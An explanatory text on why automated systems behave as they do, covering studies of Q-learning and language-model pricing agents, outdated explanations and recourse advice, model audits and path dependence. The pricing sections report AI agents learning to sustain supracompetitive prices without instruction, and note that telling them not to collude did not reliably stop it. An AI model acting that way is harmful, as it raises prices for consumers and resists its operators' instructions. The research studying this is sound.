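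The best-studied case is a market where programs set the prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. In a one-off market, competing sellers would both charge about 1.47. Any higher price is *supracompetitive*, and a monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.93.

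If both sellers charge 1.93, each earns a profit of 0.34 per period under their demand formula. If only one drops its price to 1.47, it earns 0.37 and the other earns 0.12. If both drop to 1.47, each earns 0.22. A seller charging 1.93 therefore earns either 0.34 or 0.12, depending on what the other seller's program has learned so far.

### A Q-learning duopoly, step by step

Both programs used *Q-learning*, a common form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future profit from taking action a in state s. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action is the program's next price. With 15 possible prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, there are 225 states and 3,375 entries in each table. Each period has four steps:

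1. Each program looks up the current state in its table.
2. With probability εₜ = exp(−βt), it explores by picking a price at random. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest entry.
3. Both products sell at the chosen prices, and each program records its profit, π.
4. Each program updates the one entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the new state and a′ is any price the program could charge next. The learning rate α sets how much the new result counts, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main example, α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and β is 0.000004. With that β, a program explores 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods and 2 percent after a million.

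Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 last period, and the entry for charging 1.93 again is 5.00, the highest for that state. If both repeat the price, each earns 0.34 and the state stays the same. The entry then becomes 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 5.00), or about 5.01. The other 3,374 entries do not change, so learning is slow.

If the other seller never changed its behaviour, Q-learning would eventually find the most profitable response, given enough exploration. No general guarantee covers two Q-learners facing each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, ending a session when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the outcome by

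Δ = (π̄ − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π̄ is the average profit per seller after learning, π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. Competition gives a Δ of 0 and monopoly gives 1. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average Δ ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the main example it was 85 percent, or a profit of about 0.32 per period. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

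The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. If both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the second dropped to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 percent of cases, the response made the original cut unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues use the word *collusion* only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments of this kind.

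High profits largely disappeared when punishment was impossible or mattered little. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest gains. When δ was 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, Δ fell to 16 percent, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for up to 12 percentage points of that. Adding sellers reduced Δ less, to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

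Anyone could read a program's whole table, but the program earned high profits mainly with the partner it had learned alongside. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners and switched off exploration, Δ dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Learning took about 850,000 periods on average at a typical setting. That would be 2,300 years at one price change a day, the pace of the two booksellers, or eight years at one change every five minutes. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the experiment with new partners suggests that much of this training would not carry over to a real rival.

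### Three explanations for the high prices

Calvano and colleagues knew exactly what each program would do in every state, but researchers still disagree about why prices rose. Their 2020 paper attributes the rise to reward and punishment, with each program having learned that undercutting loses more profit later than it gains now.

Another possibility is that the programs have not explored enough to discover that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that operate batteries and argued that seemingly collusive behaviour could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. If so, a better program should be able to exploit the mistake. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, report simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, and suggest that better algorithms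 may sometimes solve the problem.

However, a perfect response to a rival whose table no longer changed would have earned Calvano and colleagues' trained programs at most about 1.2 percent more on average, and usually less than 0.5 percent more.

The third explanation is an accidental correlation between the learners. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) used a simpler game in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Two players each have $2 and can keep it or invest it in a pool, which is multiplied by a factor g and split equally. With g = 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both invest. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. If neither invests, each keeps $2. Keeping the money pays 20 cents more whatever the other player does.

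Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners had no memory of past moves, so they could not punish each other. They still invested much of the time, in a repeating cycle:

1. While both invest, each program's estimate for investing reflects a partner who also invests.
2. Occasional experiments show that keeping the money pays slightly more. One program switches, and the other soon follows.
3. Both now earn only $2. Because they keep their money in almost every round, their estimates for keeping it fall quickly.
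4. They rarely try investing, so that estimate stays near its old, higher value, and both return to investing.

Each program chooses its experiments independently, but its payoffs depend on the other's moves, so errors in their estimates become correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. They approximate the learning process with smooth equations and assume that both programs start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then last only if the exploration rate is below

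1 − √((2 − g)/g).

This threshold is 67 percent for g = 1.8 and 18 percent for g = 1.2. Both players learn to keep their money above the threshold, while the outcome below it depends on their starting estimates. The coupling also disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example by calculating what the other action would have earned. If the programs start with different estimates, the equations can become chaotic, and Banchio and Mantegazza rely on simulations for that case.

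### Tests that separate the explanations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, tested the explanations by removing the programs' memory or their concern for future profit. The threat of punishment can deter a program from undercutting only if the program has both, so any high price that remains after removing one results from a failure to learn. They call this "spurious" collusion, and they call collusion sustained by punishment "genuine".

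In the simulations, programs sold identical products that cost 1 and for which buyers would pay up to 2. Programs that explored at random and had no memory almost always learned to charge about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Other programs started with estimates that were too high for every price, so they tried another price whenever one earned less than estimated. These programs settled on prices well above cost even without memory, and did not punish a forced price cut. Programs that explored at random, had memory and gave heavy weight to future profits earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits and did punish cuts.

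The cause of high prices therefore depends on the algorithm. Programs without memory cannot punish each other, so punishment cannot explain their high prices. If high prices disappear when researchers remove the programs' memory, spontaneous coupling alone cannot be the cause.

But this test does not show how memory raises prices. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argued in *Artificial Collusion* that strategies with no reward or punishment can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut. In a version with only two prices, they found that many of the high prices did not come from collusive strategies. They also objected that the profit measure can rise for reasons unrelated to collusion.

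The original experiment offers a partial answer. After a small forced price cut, both programs set their prices even lower than the cut price, which looks more like retaliation than a drift back to the resting point. However, the 2023 paper cites a finding by Epivent and Lambin that the programs also punish a rival for raising its price. A seller gains customers when its rival raises prices, so it has nothing to deter. Calvano and colleagues admit that this is puzzling but still count the behaviour as genuine collusion.

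A stricter test is whether each program's strategy is the most profitable response to the other's. In the main 2020 example, both programs met this test in about half the sessions, counting only the states that came up in normal play. They rarely met it across all 225 states, which include those reached only after a forced price cut. The evidence for learned punishment is therefore good but incomplete.

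Co-adaptation does not generally lead to high prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager et al., 2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, with one another and with copies of themselves in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. In the most striking exception, two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours actions whose value is still uncertain, kept prices close to the maximum.

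### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had merely helped stations forecast demand, a single adopter should probably have gained too. This suggests that the interaction between the two programs mattered.

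The field study of stations does not show that the programs learned to punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues (2023) note that such studies usually cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices. Researchers cannot erase the memory of a station's software or force the station to cut its price, and companies rarely disclose how their software works. Fixed rules, such as those in the price-matching programs that Hillenbrand and colleagues studied, could also cause high prices. Stations also choose when to adopt software, and two neighbours may both do so because something else in their market has changed.

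*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the petrol stations' margins may have risen because the competing algorithms were similar. But two stations that both use pricing software may have bought different products, so the petrol station study is only weak evidence for this.

### Sellers run by language models

Language models can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put a GPT-4 agent in charge of each seller in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their experiment in detail. Each run lasted 300 periods. Every period, an agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, plus the notes it wrote in the previous period. It did not know the demand formula and could not message the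 other seller.

The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. In both, they asked for the highest long-run profit. In one, they also warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while in the other they encouraged exploration and mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but higher with the prompt containing the warning, sometimes above the monopoly level.

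Agents given the first prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers restarted some runs from an earlier point, with the agent's notes replaced by text about avoiding a price war. Prices rose, which shows that the notes can influence prices. But inserting a worry about price wars is close to giving an instruction, so the test does not prove that the agents' original notes caused the original high prices.

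Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the second, only 29 percent ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below that level. Garra replicated the difference between the prompts but not the finding that both produce prices above the competitive level.

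### What happens when the sellers differ

In the main GPT-4 experiment, both sellers used the same model, prompt and kind of data. Keppo and colleagues varied these conditions using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They controlled an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. The table shows how far final prices were above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
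|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient agents, one using a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

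Most differences between sellers cut the effect by more than half. Model size was the exception, because the larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. The figure for three agents is harder to interpret. More sellers can widen the gap between competitive and monopoly prices, so percentages may not be comparable across different numbers of sellers. In the market Lee used, for example, the monopoly price is 54 percent above the competitive price with four sellers, but 31 percent with two.

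Lee tested mixtures of models from different companies, running each mixture 20 times. In each run, four sellers set prices for 200 periods, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

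| Models running the four sellers | Δ | Average price | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
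| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Δ can be low even when prices are high. The GPT-only markets had the highest average price, which was so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost customers and profit.

Mixed markets had an average Δ of 31 percent, against 40 percent for single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The particular combination of models seemed to matter more. Mixtures with Gemini did better than the average of their two single-model markets, but no individual mixture's difference remained significant in the main test after Lee corrected for seven comparisons. GPT had a much clearer effect on stability, as only 11 of 100 runs with it settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

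Lee attributes the price level mainly to how each model starts and when it stops adjusting. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both cut their prices during the first 30 periods and then barely changed them. A market with Gemini started higher and usually settled higher. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, prices stayed at 3.00.

The model that led prices upwards did not profit most. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Under Lee's demand formula, each DeepSeek seller would make 27 percent more sales and 18 percent more profit than each Gemini seller at those prices. Across the six two-model mixtures, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee says the same order appears when all four models compete, but the reported averages put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

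These results also count against punishment as a general explanation for high prices among language models. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut Gemini, it lowered its price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. Claude did so only 18 percent of the time. DeepSeek wrote notes about price wars most often, yet prices in its own markets were fairly low. But a simple count of these notes cannot distinguish fear of a price war from plans to start one.

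Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model, but how a company uses the model also matters. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in their winner-takes-all market. Agents that chose one price each period from a full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. The set-ups differed in several ways, so this comparison alone cannot show which difference mattered.

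When Bichler and colleagues mixed different set-ups, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge just below it. The first agent then occasionally cut its price to win back customers. Both agents could keep their prices above cost without settling on a fixed price.

Differences between models do not always weaken coordination. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models choose how much of several products to sell. Lee reports that pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the agents not to collude did not reliably reduce collusion, but an external system that monitored the market and imposed penalties reduced severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 percent of runs. In Garra's pricing experiment, a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not all the way to the competitive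 level.

The early experiments with identical agents are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in real markets. But they show that language models can keep prices high without being told to collude. The results for Gemini and Claude show that this can happen even when sellers use different models or when there is a fourth seller.

### How much of this is explained

Spontaneous coupling is the best-explained part. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory describes how it arises, predicts when it can last and identifies a change to the algorithm that removes it.

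Researchers can only partly explain the behaviour of patient Q-learners with memory. In 92 percent of sessions in the main example, the programs would have returned to their usual prices from any of the 225 states. But those prices differed between sessions, as did the response to a price cut. Calvano and colleagues found no recognisable pattern even among sessions that ended at the same prices. They attribute the differences to each pair's history, and no theory predicts which prices a given pair will reach.

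For language models, researchers have mostly reproduced the behaviour without explaining it. Keppo and colleagues state that their experiments do not identify a mechanism. Lee's account of opening prices and freezing is plausible, but it is based on the same runs it explains. A direct test would make Gemini open at 1.50 instead of 3.00, with everything else unchanged, and check whether the market settles at a lower price.

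## Explanations that go out of date

Researchers can read every entry in a Q-learning program's table, but the program may overwrite one of those entries in the next period. A *stale explanation* was true of a system when somebody gave it but is now false because that system, or others around it, have adapted. It may still be true of the past. If a bank refused a loan because the applicant earned less than $40,000, that remains the reason for the refusal even if the bank's next model ignores income. But the advice the applicant drew from it, to earn more and apply again, would then be out of date.

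Retraining is the simplest cause of outdated explanations. *ReasonX* (2026) simulates an update by splitting a standard income dataset in half and training a small decision tree on each half with the same settings. Some of the rules for changing the first tree's predictions did not fully hold for the second. Both halves came from the same dataset, so an explanation can fail this way even when the world has hardly changed.

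An explanation of a component can also go out of date when the component stays the same but other systems change its inputs. The statement "Bordeebook's price rises by 26.8 percent a day" was true in April 2011, but it would have become false if profnath had changed its multiplier.

The remaining cause is that people or programs act on the explanation. If a company reveals what its hiring model rewards, applicants can adapt to match. The company often then retrains the model, because its next batch of data includes their responses.

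### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem in models of whole economies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the relations in such models come from people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes the relations that economists use to predict its effects.

One of his examples is the Phillips curve, an observed link between higher inflation and higher output or lower unemployment. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether demand for their goods has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which is not. They respond partially, and adding up their responses gives

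output above normal = θβ(inflation − expected inflation), where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

Here β measures how readily sellers shift production between periods, τ² is the variance of price differences between markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, so people expect 2 percent. In a year with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above normal. An economist who plots many such years will find a reliable line, and may advise the government to aim for 4 percent permanently. Once people expect 4 percent, output returns to normal but inflation stays at 4 percent. The slope can change too. If σ² equals τ², θ is 1/2. If erratic policy then triples σ², θ falls to 1/4, and the same inflation surprise has half the effect on output.

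Expectations can make a large difference. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit could have about seven times as much effect if companies expected it to end soon as if they expected it to be permanent.

Lucas accepted that the models of the time forecast the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them, but he objected to using them to compare policies. His examples differ from the uncertainty about how the booksellers' software would treat a third seller, because the software already had a rule for that case, whereas in his examples the rule itself changes.

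### When applicants know the scoring rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats a similar problem in machine learning as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier f. The other, Contestant, has features x, can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ with the highest f(x′) − c(x, x′). Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the original x.

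For example, a company might screen applicants for programming jobs by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that tools exist to generate such activity automatically. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and 320 of the qualified and 60 of the unqualified are active on the site. The company announces that it favours active applicants, and some of the 620 inactive applicants start to fake activity. Among these 620, the qualified and unqualified are equally likely to fake it.

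| Share of inactive applicants who fake activity | Applicants who look active | Share of these who are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380 | 84% |
| 25% | 535 | 64% |
| 50% | 690 | 52% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 40% |

In the last row, activity predicts nothing, because 40 percent of active applicants are qualified, the same share as among all applicants. If the company invites only groups in which at least 60 percent are qualified, the rule fails once about 32 percent of inactive applicants fake their activity. A retrained model would then reject everyone, including the 320 qualified programmers whose activity was genuine.

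Jury can sometimes do better by anticipating how people will respond to its rule. Suppose a company wants to interview everyone who would score at least 60 on a test without coaching, and coaching can add up to ten points before it costs more than the interview is worth. If the company publishes a pass mark of 60, applicants who would have scored only 50 can get an interview. Raising the pass mark to 70 selects exactly the applicants the company wants, though those who would have scored between 60 and 69 must now pay for coaching. This kind of adjustment doesn't help with GitHub activity, because anyone can fake it easily and the result looks genuine.

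Hardt and colleagues give efficient, nearly optimal methods for some kinds of cost. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can find even a locally best rule in general.

### How often advice fails after an update

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on how to reverse an automated decision. The most common method finds the smallest change to a person's data that would make the model decide differently. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether such advice lasts. They trained a model on one dataset, generated advice for the people it rejected, and trained a second model of the same type on a changed dataset. The table shows how often the second model would still have rejected people who followed the advice.

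| Type of model | Bail records, 1978 then 1980 | School records, Jordan then Kuwait | German credit records, original then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 66.0% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76.5% | 36.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57.1% | 23.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91.4% | 50.0% | no advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |

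A model's accuracy does not predict how long its advice will last. Both neural networks were at least 99 percent accurate on the bail records in both years, yet nearly all of the small network's advice failed and almost none of the larger one's did. Only the bail records show the effect of time. The student data compare Jordan with Kuwait, which is a larger change than most updates, and cover fewer than 130 students in each country.

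Advice that asks applicants for small changes is especially fragile because it takes them only just past the model's decision boundary. Rawal and colleagues derive a formula for the case where the boundary is straight and moves a distance δ against the applicants. If the advice takes applicants an average distance m past the old boundary, a share 1 − e^(−δ/m) of it fails. That share is 63 percent when m equals δ and 18 percent when m is five times δ.

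Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore look for advice that still works after the worst change to the model within a set limit. They tested their method with logistic regression on small-business loans made in California between 1989 and 2012. After retraining, 98 percent of their advice still worked, compared with 31 and 16 percent for two standard methods. Their advice required about twice as much change from applicants as one standard method, but slightly less than the other. On two other datasets, it required 1.3 to 3.7 times as much change as the standard methods.

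Both studies used logistic regression and the same standard method on the German credit records, but about 4 percent of the advice failed in the earlier study and 46 percent in the later one. The details of the set-up must therefore matter a great deal, and these studies do not establish a single rate of decay.

Real systems may also update many times. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, continuously updated models on artificial data, starting with advice designed to survive changes to the model. After 2,000 new examples, only 29 to 35 percent of the advice still worked on one data stream, compared with 71 to 75 percent on a second and nearly all on a third. Small, frequent corrections to the advice kept at least 95 percent of it valid, but they also change what applicants must achieve while they are working towards it.

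In all of these experiments, the data changed for reasons unrelated to the advice. König and colleagues studied what happens when many people follow the advice and the model retrains on the results. In a simulation based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard advice fell by nearly 80 percent after retraining. It did not fall for people advised to change something that causes good grades rather than something merely correlated with them. König and colleagues had made the correlated factors easier to change, so the standard methods always recommended changing those. The simulation therefore shows how large the drop can be but does not measure its usual size.

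### Audits of models that providers replace

Companies that rent a language model usually cannot stop the provider from changing it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. In September 2025, the audit tested how much four models would invest in a start-up, using the same pitch but varying the founder's name and university. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was no longer available through the service used for the audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could be tested again under the same name.

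GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from elite universities, but the gap had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A preference for French names over white American ones had fallen from 0.30 to zero. Together, the nine effects in the audit had changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, GPT-4.1's university gap was almost the same, at 0.38, but the gap for Claude Fable 5.1 had risen from 0.71 to 0.88. With only one repeat per model, lasting changes are hard to tell from ordinary variation between runs.

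In DeepSeek's newer model, the bias toward elite founders shifted largely from how much they received to whether they were funded. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,400 more. In the newer model, the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

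New York City accepts a bias audit of an AI hiring tool for up to a year, but the providers in Facchini's study promise at most six months' notice of changes, and sometimes none. A model can be replaced within weeks. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and from 8 October it sent requests for the older model to the newer one. An audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash finished on its release day would have described what customers got under that name for only eight weeks.

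Research has trouble keeping up with new models. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). In 35 of the studies, at least one of the models already had a successor, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer version. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures may not be typical of the field.

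Auditors at least know to test a model again when a new version is released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that current evaluations assume a model's weights stay fixed once it is in use. If models learned from their users, an audit could become outdated without a new release.

### Do explanations based on incentives last longer?

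Explanations may last if they describe incentives or constraints instead of current behaviour. Lucas relied on this idea in expecting β to be fairly stable. He thought it reflected how well goods keep and how willing people are to work more now and less later, neither of which inflation policy alters. Pricing programs also provide some support. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the old descriptions of how each pair behaved no longer applied, but profits recovered most of the way to their former level.

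Facchini's results also partly fit the reply. Facchini suggests that the models favour elite universities because they learned from similar data, which reflects the habits of past investors. That would explain why the preference appeared in all sixteen runs, across five providers. But the preference ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations, and the explanation gives no way to predict where in that range a new model will fall. The experiment also did not test whether similar training data caused the preference.

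König and colleagues constructed a harder test, in which advice fails even though it targets a real cause. Half of the applicants for a job have a degree. Each applicant also has a hidden level of independence, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their level exceeds 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it exceeds 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while people without one are active only if they are qualified. The company accepts applicants who have at least an even chance of being qualified. It therefore rejects only those with neither a degree nor any activity, and it advises them to get a degree.

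A degree helps the newcomers by lowering the level of independence they need to qualify. But all of them have independence below 0.55, so only the 18 percent between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, compared with 55 percent of people who already had degrees. Once newcomers make up more than about 14 percent of degree holders, fewer than half of the whole group is qualified, and a retrained model rejects everyone in it. The causal explanation that a degree makes people better qualified is still true, but the prediction that it will get them accepted is now false, because acceptance also depends on who else has a degree.

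König and colleagues prove that advice remains valid if no hidden factor confounds the relationships and neither the model nor the advice uses signals that result from being qualified, such as GitHub activity. But dropping those signals may make the model much less accurate.

Incentives and constraints can change too. GitHub activity was informative while it took effort to produce, but an automatic tool removed that constraint. Grossman notes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that other economists have used Lucas's argument to criticise his own method of comparing policies. If people expect the government to change its rule again, their behaviour under the present rule also reflects that expectation.

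An audit's result can stay valid for longer if the model's owner may make only certain changes. *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies owners who may change a model freely as long as they preserve the audited property, such as equal acceptance rates for two groups. The result then stays valid after every update, but only if the owner keeps to that condition.

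Lucas recommended that governments announce their rules, because outsiders can forecast people's responses only when both sides understand the policy in the same way. This seems to conflict with the hiring example, where announcing the rule ruined it. But a secret rule would probably leak gradually as applicants compared results, and the company would not know how many had worked it out. With a published rule and known costs, it can at least calculate the response in advance, as with the pass mark of 70.

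## Path dependence: identical populations that end up in different places

A fixed, public rule can still produce different outcomes if chance plays a part at each step. *Path dependence* is the sensitivity of a final outcome to early chance events. Puffert points out in *Path dependence* that explaining the result of such a process requires looking at its history, because current conditions such as technology and preferences do not determine it.

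### An urn with one red ball and one black

The standard example is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3, and after a second red the probability rises to 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two reds and a black can come in three orders, each with probability 1/12, for a total of 1/4. The same holds with the colours swapped, so after three draws the urn is equally likely to contain one, two, three or four red balls.

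This pattern continues however long the drawing goes on. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the general result that the share of red balls always settles at some value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An observer who knows the rule perfectly cannot say whether a new urn will end up 5 percent red or 95 percent red, but does know that one urn in ten will end up more than 90 percent red. Studying the rule further would not help the observer predict where a particular urn will settle.

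Watching the draws helps predict the urn's final share of red. If 8 of the first 10 draws are red, the expected final share is 75 percent, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If 80 of the first 100 are red, the expected share is 79 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Early draws have the largest effects. Changing the first draw from black to red raises the expected final share from one third to two thirds, while changing the hundredth raises it by only about one point.

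*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) uses a stricter definition, under which the order of past events must matter. Pólya's urn does not meet it, because the urn's future depends only on how many balls of each colour it holds. Page also distinguishes path dependence from chaos. Every Pólya urn starts exactly the same, so measuring the starting state more precisely would not improve the forecast.

A small change to the rule can make the outcome predictable. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the urn always ends up half red. In the urn model of predictive policing, the region with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. If both regions had the same crime rate, that urn would behave like Pólya's, and the patrols could settle at any split.

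Pemantle explains that draws from a Pólya urn that settles at 70 percent red follow the same pattern as independent draws with a fixed 70 percent chance of red. Someone who has only the record of one urn therefore cannot tell whether red got ahead by luck or was more likely from the start, and would need records from several urns to find out.

### Music Lab

Cultural markets normally have only one history, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts created several in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each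 song. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors who saw the download counts got a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 when one song has them all. Their measure of unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds:

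U = the average of |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)| over all songs i and all pairs of worlds j and k,

where pⱼ(i) is song i's share of downloads in world j. With 48 songs, multiplying U by 24 gives the proportion of downloads that would have to move to other songs to make two worlds match. The table gives unpredictability in that form, using the original values as Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list them. For visitors who saw no counts, it compares random halves of the group.

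| Layout | Inequality, no counts | Inequality, counts shown | Unpredictability, no counts | Unpredictability, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | 0.25 | 0.35 | 12% | 19% |
| Ranked list | 0.20 | 0.51 | 10% | 30% |

Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular and harder to predict. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly with them, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Since the songs were the same and the groups differed only by chance, Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the groups could not remove this unpredictability.

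Krumme and colleagues reproduced these results fairly closely with a modified urn model, in which a listener picks a song according to the appeal of its title, its position on the screen and its download count, then downloads it with a probability that depends only on the song. The model gives an inequality of 0.52 and an unpredictability of 29 percent for the ranked list. This suggests that the counts influenced which songs people tried but not whether they liked them. People also clicked more on songs near the top of a randomly ordered list, so part of the ranked list's effect probably came from position.

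### How far popularity corrects itself

An option can lose a lucky early lead. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives a condition for *lock-in*, where an inferior option stays ahead for good. For this to happen, there must be some level of popularity at which the next person chooses the option with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices.

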